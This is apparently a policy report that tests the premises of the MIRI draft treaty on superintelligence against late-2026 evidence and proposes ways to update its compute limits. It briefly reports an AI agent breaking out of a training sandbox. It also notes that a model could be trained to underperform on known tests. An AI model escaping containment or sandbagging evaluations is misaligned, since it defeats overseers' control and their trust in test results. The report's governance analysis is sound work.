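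The wider groups are too large to interview in full. The drafters count roughly a million employees at the main AI hardware companies, and think that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and well precedented, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on whether interviewees can lie without being caught. Interviews are also less useful if one researcher directs a hundred AI agents, because a secret project then needs fewer people, which leaves fewer to interview and fewer who might report it. Even an honest researcher may not know every method the agents tried overnight.

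A capable model might also let more people do the work, including those who understand the basics but couldn't design a training method alone. There's no good estimate of how many people that would add, but the few hundred experts of 2025 would no longer be a safe upper limit.

The premise has weakened but not failed, since Google's figures suggest that people still guide most of the work. Article IX also allows for new checks, because its list is explicitly incomplete. Auditors could examine researchers' instructions to AI agents and the records of what the agents do, which may be more informative than asking people afterwards.

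### Training needs much faster connections than inference

With 2025 algorithms, large-scale training needs much more bandwidth (data per second between chips) than inference, because the chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters.

The draft relies on this difference in its definition of a networked cluster, its connection limits and its restrictions on research into decentralised training. The drafters set the cluster limit at 25 gigabits per second partly because ordinary internet connections are slower. Limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay before data arrives) also appear in five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

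For several years, researchers have been reducing the need for fast connections by having separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and combine the results only occasionally. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens this way, with machines on three continents. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is six times the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring, but less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025.

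Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training and better hardware among the trends that make a compute threshold harder to maintain. As both improve, a violator could use smaller sites, scattered machines or even consumer graphics cards.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further, because much of it consists of generating attempts at a task. In the earlier example of a developer improving an old model's programming skill, those attempts used 80% of the compute. That part is inference, so slow connections would hardly hinder it.

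Small groups of chips can also reach the compute ceilings without any of these methods. Under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, 128 H100s is about the largest group that could keep fast connections. At the chip speeds the drafters assume, that group would reach the post-training ceiling in nine days and the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in three months.

This premise has weakened. Slower connections would still make a very large training run less efficient, so they're useful as one check among several, but inspectors couldn't treat them as proof that nobody is training.

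### Advanced chips come from a few firms

Article VI depends on a supply chain narrow enough to monitor. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designed the vast majority of AI chips in 2025, and TSMC made most AI chips with one family of production processes that probably only two or three factories could run.

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in 2026, still describe a very concentrated industry. TSMC makes the logic chips and also dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. No other company offers this packaging at a comparable scale and yield. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect the supply chain to disperse in the next few years and consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today.

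China is the main uncertainty. The drafters acknowledge that it has "an emerging domestic supply chain", and one of their examples of a covered chip cluster is CloudMatrix 384, a system from the Chinese company Huawei. Koopmanschap and Barten put 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in China, or about 5.5%. But smuggled imports could account for a large part of that figure, so it is little evidence of how many chips Chinese factories make.

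Higher Chinese chip output wouldn't make Article VI unworkable while China was a member, because inspectors could monitor its factories too. It would matter much more if China refused to join or later left. The coalition's export controls would then have less effect, because China could replace more of the chips they blocked with its own.

This premise has held. It could weaken if better methods made less advanced chips good enough for dangerous training, because those chips are easier to make in secret. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect a hidden factory to be easier to find than a hidden data centre large enough to matter, so the controls on chip supply are unlikely to be the first part of the agreement to fail.

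### Clauses that reach beyond deep learning

All the models discussed above are based on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, but the draft's ban on ASI, definition of AI and research limits also cover other approaches to AI.

The drafters chose a broad definition of AI partly because, if governments banned only machine learning, ambitious researchers might look for a technique outside the legal definition and race ahead with it. They took the definition from a US whistleblower bill and admit that it may be too broad. They would like to make clear that it doesn't apply to obviously safe software such as spellcheckers.

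The drafters also think researchers could find much more efficient algorithms, because people learn from far less data than today's AIs do. A small team with ordinary computers might then do work that now needs a large company.

The premise that frontier AI means deep learning has held so far. The changes of 2026 came from more post-training, more inference and better pre-training, all of which still use neural networks. The broad clauses are a sensible precaution, but they would give inspectors little to work with. Scher and colleagues concede that a new paradigm would probably force governments to update the agreement, and that enforcement could become substantially harder if the paradigm needed fewer AI chips. Inspectors might learn almost nothing about it by counting FLOP and registering chips.

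### What the drafters said about waiting

Scher and colleagues warned that rapid feedback loops in AI research, the spread of AI hardware, and a looser chip supply chain would become more likely the longer governments waited. At least the early stages of the feedback loops now seem to be here, but the chip supply chain mostly hasn't loosened.

They also thought that large secret government data centres probably didn't exist in 2025, but that governments might build some once they saw AI's strategic importance. There's no reliable public way to check whether they have. If they have, a declaration of known data centres would leave out the sites that matter most.

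They chose to limit training because they hoped to act before a model could cause catastrophe or automate much of AI development just by running. After that point, governments would have to police inference too, which is also their main argument against waiting.

They deliberately chose a fairly permissive design so that people could keep using current AI services. They also discuss decommissioning the chips and their supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough infrastructure for ASI. They thought the benefits of keeping the chips justified the shorter warning time, as long as inspectors could verify how people used them.

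That judgement looks worse now that inference itself may be dangerous. Negotiators starting today would have to add serious monitoring of what models do, or require many more chips to be switched off than the drafters intended. Either change would make it harder to win support for the agreement than for the 2025 version.

| Premise in 2025 | Clause in the MIRI draft | Evidence in late 2026 | What fails if the premise is false | Status |
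| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running existing models can't substantially advance AI research | Article VII: existing models may keep running | METR finds roughly doubled progress at Anthropic, probably mostly because of AI; Google reported no significant overall acceleration in October | Telling training from inference no longer shows that a data centre is safe | Failed |
| Capability comes mainly from large training runs | Article IV: ceilings on training | Post-training and inference add a lot, but pre-training still matters | Old models improve without breaking a ceiling | Weakened |
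| Released models are tolerable without large post-training | Article IV: lower ceiling for post-training | Open-weight models keep improving, and small changes can help a lot | Dangerous models stay in use on undeclared chips | Weakened |
| A few thousand people do the important research | Article IX: interviews, employment checks and auditors | AI does a growing share of the work, though people still guide most of it | Small secret projects leave few people to question | Weakened |
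| Training needs much more bandwidth than inference | Articles II, VII and VIII: cluster definition, connection limits and research limits | Distributed training works at moderate scale, and much reinforcement learning is inference | Slow connections don't rule out illegal training | Weakened |
| A few firms make advanced AI chips | Article VI: production monitoring and export limits | Supply is still concentrated; China's output is uncertain | New chips reach undeclared sites, and outsiders can do without the coalition's exports | Held |
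| Frontier AI uses deep learning | Articles IV to VII: limits based on FLOP and AI chips | The main advances still use neural networks | Only the general ban and the research limits still apply | Held |

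## Can an agreement be updated fast enough after it is signed?

Five of those seven premises weakened or failed within about a year of the MIRI draft's publication, so governments that signed it would have to start changing it almost immediately. They would also need to lower the FLOP limits regularly. To allow for such changes, the draft gives the coalition a quick procedure for updating technical details and a separate one for amendments.

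### Changing the rules under the MIRI draft

Most technical changes start with the Coalition Technical Body. Under Article III, its Director-General proposes new definitions and inspection procedures, and Article IV lets the Body modify the FLOP ceilings in the same way. The United States and China can each veto any of these changes.

The draft doesn't specify when an ordinary change takes effect, or how long a member has to veto it. A new ceiling might apply as soon as the Body adopts it and last until a member vetoes it, or it might remain a proposal until the Executive Council approves it. If China accepted a lower ceiling and the United States said nothing for six months, a developer couldn't tell which ceiling applied. One extra sentence would fix this, such as "A change takes effect after 14 days unless a council member vetoes it in writing."

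The emergency rule is clearer. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and each member again has a veto. Speed matters because 1,000 H100s can reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in 12 days, so an entire training run could finish before a lower threshold took effect if the change came a month late.

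The emergency limit lasts only thirty days, so a developer who wants to train above it could wait and start on day 31. The Director-General might respond by issuing the same cut again, which no clause forbids. Repeating it every month would make a temporary power permanent, and a member who objected probably couldn't dismiss the Director-General on its own, because that is also a council decision. Negotiators should decide whether to allow renewals. They also need a rule for runs in progress, because a cut could put a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP over the limit the day after inspectors approved it.

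Article XIII is meant to provide the evidence for changing the limits. The Body's officials may run any tests they choose on any model from a declared training run, at their own facilities or in a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues want the Body to learn what capabilities a given amount of training compute produces, so that it notices if methods are improving despite the research ban. Officials could also examine the training data for signs that a developer is preparing a model to automate AI research.

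However, the Body does not have to propose anything, whatever the test results are. The tests also miss models trained with less than 10²² FLOP, because nobody has to declare those training runs.

Bigger changes need an amendment under Article XIV. The council sends its proposal to all members with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once the council's members agree. Scher and colleagues describe this in their notes as a high bar that requires substantial support from the parties, but the article requires the support of only two governments, the United States and China, which could quickly rewrite the whole text if they agreed.

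Other countries can comment at a review conference every three years. Review conferences for the nuclear and biological weapons treaties take place every five years, but the drafters think even three may be too long for AI. If methods improve threefold a year, a fixed limit becomes 27 times looser between conferences.

The MIRI draft's revision rules get a 3 on the four-step scale, because the Body and the council have clear powers but the ordinary procedure has no timetable. Miotti's treaty gets a 2, because it has no amendment procedure and leaves the thresholds to an agency that doesn't exist yet.

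### A veto on the second cut

Suppose the agreement takes effect on 1 January 2028 with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which suits the methods then in use. The research ban works poorly, so methods keep improving threefold a year, and the Body proposes a matching cut to the ceiling every January. Both council members accept the first cut, but one vetoes the second, and no further cut passes.

| January | Ceiling needed to stay as strict (FLOP) | Ceiling in force (FLOP) | Compute a legal run would have needed with 2028 methods (FLOP) |
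| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2029 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| 2030 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2031 | 3.7 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2032 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

The Director-General could impose the 2030 cut as an emergency measure, but the measure would lapse at the end of the month. By the first review conference, in January 2031, the ceiling would be nine times looser than the negotiators intended. A year later it would be 27 times looser.

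A member could veto the cut without planning to cheat. Its hospitals might have medical projects just below the old ceiling, its scientists might estimate that methods improve by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 3, or it might be using its veto to win a concession on tariffs.

The consensus rule lets either member block an increase in the ceiling, as the drafters wanted. If one member had asked in 2030 to raise it back to 10²⁴ FLOP, the other could have refused. But either member can also block a cut, and while methods improve, an unchanged ceiling becomes less restrictive every year.

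A better rule would let the Body's proposed cuts take effect unless both members objected, but still require both to agree to any increase. The drafters worry that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions, so the rule would need to limit the size of these cuts, such as to threefold per year, and require consensus for anything larger. Each government might still fear that the Body would side with its rival, but both would have approved the Director-General, and the limit would reduce the damage a biased one could do.

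Smaller, more frequent cuts would also help. If the ceiling is cut once a year, it is almost three times as high as it should be by the end of December. Cutting it by 24% every quarter gives the same yearly reduction and keeps it from ever being more than about a third too high.

### Procedures in treaties already in force

Governments have dealt with changing technology before, and several treaties let them update technical rules without every member's consent.

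| Procedure | How a change passes | Can one state block it? | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, lists of chemicals | Automatically, if no member objects within 90 days of a favourable council recommendation; otherwise by a decision of the members' conference | No, but it can delay it | About a year without an objection; nearly 20 months for the Novichok agents |
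| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | By consensus if possible; otherwise by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries | No | Usually eight to ten months after the vote |
| Safety of Life at Sea convention, technical rules | By a two-thirds vote, and then automatically unless enough members object | No, but it can exempt itself | Normally at least 18 months after the vote |
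| EU AI Act, compute threshold | By a decision of the European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects | No | Up to three months after the decision, or six if either body asks for more time |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes. It covers every change to the lists of chemicals, but states can't use it to weaken the rules on challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest adding a similar distinction to their draft.

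Members first used the procedure to change the lists after Sergei and Yulia Skripal were poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals in October 2018, and the Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019. Russia, which had its own proposal, objected within the 90 days, so the decision went to the conference of all members. The conference approved both proposals in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

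So a single objection delayed the change but couldn't block it. The delay did limited harm because the convention's general definition already made it illegal to use a Novichok agent as a weapon. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. The MIRI draft also backs up its training ceiling with a general rule, a ban on ASI, but that rule offers weaker protection because inspectors can't measure ASI. If progress is threefold each year, a 20-month delay would loosen the ceiling about sixfold.

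The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer precedent because its members have repeatedly tightened its numerical limits. The original text required members only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Such an "adjustment" binds every member, including any that voted against it, and takes effect six months after the official notice. In practice, members have made these decisions by consensus, but a state that resists knows the others could outvote it.

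Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the treaty already controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI agreement could make the same distinction by allowing adjustments to FLOP and chip limits but requiring an amendment to regulate a new activity, such as inference.

Under the Montreal voting rule, the MIRI draft's two-member council would still need both votes, because one vote is less than two-thirds. The vote would have to include more members, perhaps with separate majorities for countries that develop advanced AI and countries that don't. The United States and China both accepted the risk of being outvoted on ozone. They would find that risk harder to accept with AI, because nobody has a substitute for a more capable model, whereas companies had good substitutes for most uses of CFCs.

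Maritime safety rules became faster to update once members' silence counted as acceptance. Under the 1960 version of the Safety of Life at Sea convention, an amendment needed express acceptance from two-thirds of the members. Members adopted amendments between 1966 and 1973, but too few governments completed the paperwork for any of them to take effect. Under the 1974 version, an amendment to the technical rules takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this "tacit acceptance" procedure to bring in a security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004.

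A state that objects to an amendment to a maritime treaty can exempt itself from it. That is tolerable for ships, because other countries can still check them in port, but if the United States or China exempted itself from a lower training ceiling, the ceiling would fail to serve its purpose. An AI agreement should therefore use tacit acceptance but allow no exemptions.

The EU's procedure is the fastest of the four. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as algorithms and hardware improve. The Parliament and the Council of the EU can reject the change but can't rewrite it. The Council needs a qualified majority to reject it, so no single country has a veto. This works because EU members already accept common laws and a common court. Crossing the threshold also triggers extra duties rather than a ban, so a mistake does less harm. Governments that distrust each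 other are unlikely to give an international official the same freedom.

### Would the new limit be law at home?

A treaty body can lower a limit without changing the law companies must obey. An American court dealt with this problem in 2006 in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (*NRDC v. EPA*).

The case was about methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries had to phase out by 2005 under the Montreal Protocol, except for "critical uses" that the members approved. At later meetings the members approved some American uses and added conditions, including on existing stocks. The NRDC, an environmental group, sued because it thought the agency's regulations let companies produce and use more methyl bromide than these decisions permitted.

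The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group. It held that decisions made after ratification were political commitments between governments, which American courts could not enforce as law. If courts could enforce them, an international meeting could make American law without Congress, which the judges thought would raise serious constitutional questions.

The ruling leaves a way around the problem, which is for Congress to decide in advance what an agency must do when a treaty is updated. The US Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include its adjustments, and it requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out if the treaty's schedule becomes faster. The decisions about methyl bromide were not adjustments, so these provisions did not cover them.

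An emergency cut by the Director-General would be much more like those methyl bromide decisions. Unless Congress had acted first, a US company could train above the new ceiling without breaking American law, even though the United States would be breaching the agreement. US agencies also normally have to publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, so an emergency cut would expire at about the time it became binding on companies. American law has exceptions for urgent cases and for foreign affairs, but a developer could challenge their use in court.

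Alongside the agreement, Congress would therefore need to pass a law naming an official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, to adopt the Body's lower limits within a day or two. Leaving this until the first emergency would be risky. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI moves at a "lightning pace" while policy and legislation move very slowly.

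Amendments are harder still. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it made the president promise to submit any later amendment for its consent. It would probably demand the same for an AI agreement. Under the MIRI draft, amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees, but they could then have to wait months or years for a Senate vote. This is another reason to put the numbers in annexes rather than the main text.

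### Limits that change without a vote

Negotiators could avoid many of these fights by writing the changes into the agreement from the start. The simplest way is a schedule, such as a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the first year that falls to a third of its previous level every January. Negotiators would agree on the schedule at signature, and nobody would have to measure anything to set later ceilings. Either council member could stop the cuts only by persuading the other to amend the agreement. The original Montreal Protocol also scheduled cuts, which its members later sped up.

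A schedule fails if its rate is wrong. If the ceiling fell to a third of its level each year for four years but methods improved by a factor of only 1.9 a year, the ceiling would end up about six times stricter than intended. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would be more than 120 times too loose.

The schedule also needs a floor. If the ceiling fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring, after a little over four years. After another two years it would reach 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in less than 12 days. Inspectors couldn't enforce a ban on runs that small.

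These problems are manageable if the Body is allowed to correct the rate. Each year it could estimate progress from the tests under Article XIII and adjust the next cut within a range set by the agreement, perhaps between 1.5-fold and fivefold. If the council couldn't agree on a correction outside that range, the scheduled cut would go ahead, so the ceiling would keep falling.

### Limits tied to the best models

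A limit can also be set relative to the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the day. A rule might cover the ten largest developers, or every training run that uses more than 1% of the compute used in the largest one. The Body would take the measurements from companies' declarations, and the formula would update the limit automatically. This works well for deciding which companies to supervise, because the list stays short as training runs grow.

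A ban on training runs above 1% of the largest run's size would loosen as the largest runs grew. If they grow 4.5-fold a year, the ceiling rises about 20-fold in two years, regardless of the danger. A company, or a project in a country outside the agreement, could raise everyone's limit by training a bigger model. A company could also distort the measurement by keeping a very capable model secret.

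If the agreement had already stopped the largest training runs, the frontier would hardly move. A relative limit would then in effect bar any new model from outperforming a particular old one. That is a sensible aim, but inspectors would have to test models' capabilities to enforce it.

### Limits triggered by tests

The MIRI draft already has a trigger of this kind for runs above 10²² FLOP. Under Article IV, the Body can ask for copies of a model during training. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause that run or a class of runs until it considers them safe. This could be more useful than a new FLOP threshold because it depends on what the model can do. But the article doesn't define "worrisome", and either council member could presumably veto the pause, as it can any other decision by the Body.

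Amodei wants testing to be central to national AI law. In June 2026 he proposed mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, Axios reports. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would combine risk assessments, testing and auditing with evaluators stationed inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider controls on the pace of frontier AI. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators and gives them access similar to that of employees. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, so his plan would fit an agreement that slows AI better than one that bans it.

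Evaluators inside a company could notice a dangerous new ability between formal tests. It would be much harder to give American evaluators anything like an employee's access to a Chinese laboratory, or Chinese evaluators the same access to an American one. The Body's inspectors would be a more realistic substitute, though they would see less.

A test can underestimate a model if the developer trained the model to do badly on known tests, or if officials don't know the best way to prompt it. Test questions also go out of date once every model answers them correctly, so the council would end up arguing over new tests instead of new FLOP numbers. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors have to confirm which model, data and code a developer used before they can trust an evaluation. Even a verified low score doesn't prove that the rule prevents the harm, because somebody has to show separately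 that a model below the agreed score is safe enough.

For these reasons, test results should be able to stop a run early but shouldn't by themselves permit a run above the FLOP ceiling. That way, the ceiling still applies if the tests are wrong.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

The newest alternative came from OpenAI, a company that such an agreement would restrict. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. To pass each successive threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

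*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a passage saying that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so the argument for limits doesn't depend on AI having bad aims. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent superintelligence until the risks are under control, while OpenAI would let companies build it in steps.

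OpenAI would measure progress with perplexity, the text-prediction score that Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, alongside other evaluations. Passing the first threshold would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model is doing. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*.

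That is too harsh, since OpenAI has already shown some restraint. In September, it temporarily halted work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI, the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But as a treaty provision, the proposal would get only a 2, because its two principles come with no procedure. Faisal also points out that Altman and Brockman don't mention governments.

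The phrase "relative to people" causes a deeper problem. Perplexity can't show how a model's abilities compare with people's, because language models passed people at predicting text years ago. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small models were better than people at guessing the next token. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which abilities will appear at which perplexity, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz. Negotiators would need other tests, and would have to choose whether to compare models with an average adult, the best experts or whole organisations.

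They would also have to decide whether people may use AI during the comparison. If scientists may use AI assistants, every better assistant raises the human score, and the limit rises with it. A treaty would need to fix the human baseline, for example as the performance of named groups of experts without AI help in a particular year.

One advantage of a perplexity limit for the council is that, left unchanged, it doesn't loosen as pre-training improves. A member that vetoed an increase would therefore keep pre-training at its current level, as the drafters intended. The limit would still miss gains from post-training and inference, which Mowshowitz estimates make up at least half of overall progress.

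OpenAI's second principle would work with any of these measures. In a treaty, it would put the burden of proof on the developer who wants a higher limit, and the Body would judge the evidence before the council voted. Combined with scheduled cuts to the FLOP ceiling, it would let one member block a relaxation but not the cuts.

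## How could an unsigned draft be kept up to date?

Those procedures all require an agreement that is already in force. Until then, a draft changes only when its drafters revise it, and years may pass between publication and the start of negotiations. The AI drafts have been revised, but mostly to fix the wording.

### What the drafters have changed so far

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion treaty to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out two months before the MIRI draft. The two share whole paragraphs, so the companion treaty can fairly be treated as the MIRI draft's first version. Scher and colleagues have since produced a third version of the MIRI draft itself.

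| Feature | Companion treaty | MIRI draft, earlier version | MIRI draft, current version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governing council | 15 seats, mostly majority votes | United States and China, by consensus | Same |
| Defined terms | 16 | 17 | 20 |
| Ceiling for new training | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ceiling for post-training | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Monitoring starts at | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
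| Speed of one H100, in trillions of operations per second | 990 | 990 | 989 |
| Largest unmonitored cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of memory |

The training limits all stayed the same, although they would in effect have become about four times looser since August 2025 if methods improved threefold each year. The change from 990 to 989 only corrects a rounded figure.

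The most useful edit names the three limits (one is the "Strict Threshold") and defines them in Article II so that other clauses can refer to them. It also extends the whitelist of training methods, which used to apply only to runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, to every run above 10²² FLOP. A medical project with permission to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have to use approved methods too.

Scher and colleagues also removed a contradiction about medium-sized runs. Their earlier notes described "reporting but not approval", while the paper required approval. Other edits make the text more diplomatic. For example, the notes on Article V used to describe consolidated chips as easier to "strike in a crisis of confidence", and now describe them as easier to disable if necessary.

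The new memory test is the only change to a limit, and it introduced an inconsistency. Ten of NVIDIA's H200 chips have about 1,410 gigabytes of memory but only the speed of ten H100s. Article II now counts them as a covered chip cluster, but Article V still exempts anything with a capacity below 16 H100-equivalents, so the same ten chips may stay outside monitored facilities. In their notes, the drafters still explain that memory matters less than speed.

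An easily missed change in the wording of the ban may matter most to lawyers. Each party "shall not" develop ASI in the companion treaty, but "does not" develop it in the MIRI draft. English-language treaties normally use "shall" for legal duties, and governments often avoid the word when they want a political promise that no court can enforce. The MIRI draft still uses "shall" elsewhere and refers to the parties' "obligations", so the ban is probably meant to be binding, but a government that wanted to escape it could argue otherwise.

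Scher and colleagues also published a conference version in 2026. It has the same limits but leaves out the appendices, which contain the agreement itself, and refers readers to the full paper. An official who found only this version would have no clauses to negotiate from.

Miotti wrote the 2023 text of the compute cap treaty with Akash Wasil, an independent researcher. In their summary of Article III, they write that both thresholds "will need to be lowered over time". The article itself is weaker, because it commits members only to reviewing the upper threshold every year and recognises that both numbers "will be updated".

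The September 2025 revision kept the upper threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year, that threshold became about 7.5 times looser in the 22 months between the two versions. Miotti and Wasil had included an annual review in the treaty, but nobody applied it to the draft.

### Three texts that waited for governments

Campaigners against nuclear weapons have maintained a draft for much longer. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. A group of lawyers, scientists and doctors then wrote a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention to show what such a treaty could look like. It provided for a new agency, detailed verification and destruction of the weapons in five phases.

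Campaign groups wrote the text, but they needed a government to submit it to the UN, which Costa Rica did in 1997. The groups revised it once, in 2007, to reflect legal, technical and political developments, and Costa Rica and Malaysia had the new version circulated to every UN member. Because no states were negotiating, the drafters had no national positions to put in brackets, so they discussed the disputed questions in a published commentary instead.

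In 2008 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, called the model treaty "a good point of departure". But when governments negotiated a ban in 2017, they started from a new text. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is short and omits most of the model's verification system, leaving a "competent international authority" to be chosen later. No nuclear-armed states took part. The model still had some influence through the people involved, since a Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte Gómez, presided over the talks.

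Revising a draft every ten years was tolerable for nuclear weapons because warheads changed little between 1997 and 2007. But if AI methods became three times as efficient each year, a compute limit left unchanged for ten years would end up allowing systems that would originally have needed about 59,000 times as much compute.

The Chemical Weapons Convention began as a "rolling text", a single draft that negotiators keep correcting until they agree. A committee of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva started the draft in 1984 and published an updated version in each annual report, even though the committee's chair changed every year. The draft bound no government while it was being negotiated.

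The committee put disputed words in square brackets and recorded objections in footnotes. It kept less mature material in a second appendix, where it could remain under discussion without delaying the main text. Negotiators reading a new version could therefore see which parts were nearly settled.

The finished treaty kept much of the structure, including declarations, supervision of the chemical industry and short-notice inspections. Political decisions, rather than better wording, settled the hardest disputes. In May 1991, for example, the United States dropped its demand to keep 2% of its chemical weapons until every state able to make them had joined.

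By early 1992 the rolling text was still full of brackets marking disputed passages. In March, Australia put forward a complete draft that replaced those passages with compromises. The committee's German chair, Adolf von Wagner, then produced his own draft without brackets, and the conference adopted the result in September. Both drafts took most of their language from the rolling text.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, also have a rolling text. States began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014. The Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, issued the first version of the text in 2024 and revised it several times over the next two years. Because the chair writes the text, it mostly offers a single compromise wording for states to accept or criticise. This makes it easier to read than the chemical weapons drafts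 but hides some of the disagreement.

In September 2025, 42 states declared that the chair's draft on autonomous weapons was a good enough basis for negotiations. The group works by consensus, so any one state could still block them. On 21 November 2026 the states agreed to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The experts have two years to write the rules, and governments haven't decided whether to make them legally binding. There is no final text yet, so nobody can tell how much of the chair's draft will remain.

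People drafting AI agreements can revise their texts regularly and sort provisions into two levels of maturity, as the chemical weapons negotiators did. Bracketing the text that governments dispute is harder, because no government has taken a position on these drafts. But the drafts already differ from one another, so a maintained draft could print the companion treaty's 15-seat council beside the MIRI draft's two-seat council, with a note on who is likely to prefer each.

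The square brackets in the MIRI draft mark missing annexes and, in one case, the price of 16 chips. A diplomat would expect brackets to mark rival wordings, so the drafters should use ordinary notes for anything else.

### Rewriting the 16-chip limit

The limit on unmonitored clusters is a good clause to practise updating, because it goes out of date faster than the others. The limit is 16, which is twice the number that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls clearly safe, according to a footnote from the book. The drafters thought 16 was "likely still safe for some time yet", but gave no date for checking this.

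The first job is to separate the duty from the number. At the moment the number 16 appears in Article II, twice in Article V and again in an appendix, which is how the memory test reached one place and not the others. The main text needs only a duty that can stay the same for decades:

> Each Party shall keep every covered chip cluster in a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body. Annex A defines a covered chip cluster.

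The annex would then hold the figures, with a date and with brackets around whatever is still open:

> A networked cluster of AI chips is covered if it has at least [16] [8] H100-equivalents of computing capacity or at least [1,280] [640] gigabytes of accelerator memory. This clause was drafted in December 2026 and is next due for review in June 2027.

The words "at least" settle the case of exactly 16 chips, which the current Article V leaves out. Limiting the rule to networked clusters keeps it from covering unconnected chips in different cities.

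Each number also needs a record of why the drafters chose it. Scher and colleagues give their reasons in the notes to Articles II and V, but they don't specify what evidence would make them change the number. A record for this limit might look like this:

| Reason for the limit | Basis in 2025 | Evidence that should start a review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few individuals own this much hardware | 16 H100s cost about $500,000 | The same capacity costs less than $100,000 |
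| An illegal training run on it would be too slow | Two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Matching that run takes less than six months |
| A lower limit would be too hard to enforce | The drafters' judgement | Searchers in a trial find most clusters of eight chips |

The triggers in the last column are only suggestions, but even rough ones are useful. If methods improve threefold a year, the time 16 H100s would take to match a mid-2025 run of 10²⁴ FLOP fell below six months in about October 2026. At tenfold a year, this happened in February 2026, and at 1.9-fold it will happen in August 2027. On the drafters' assumption, the limit is already overdue for review.

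The price trigger would take longer to reach. If the price of the same capacity halved every two years, it would fall from $500,000 to $100,000 in about four and a half years. A single review date would be too late for one trigger and needlessly early for the other, so it makes more sense to give each its own date.

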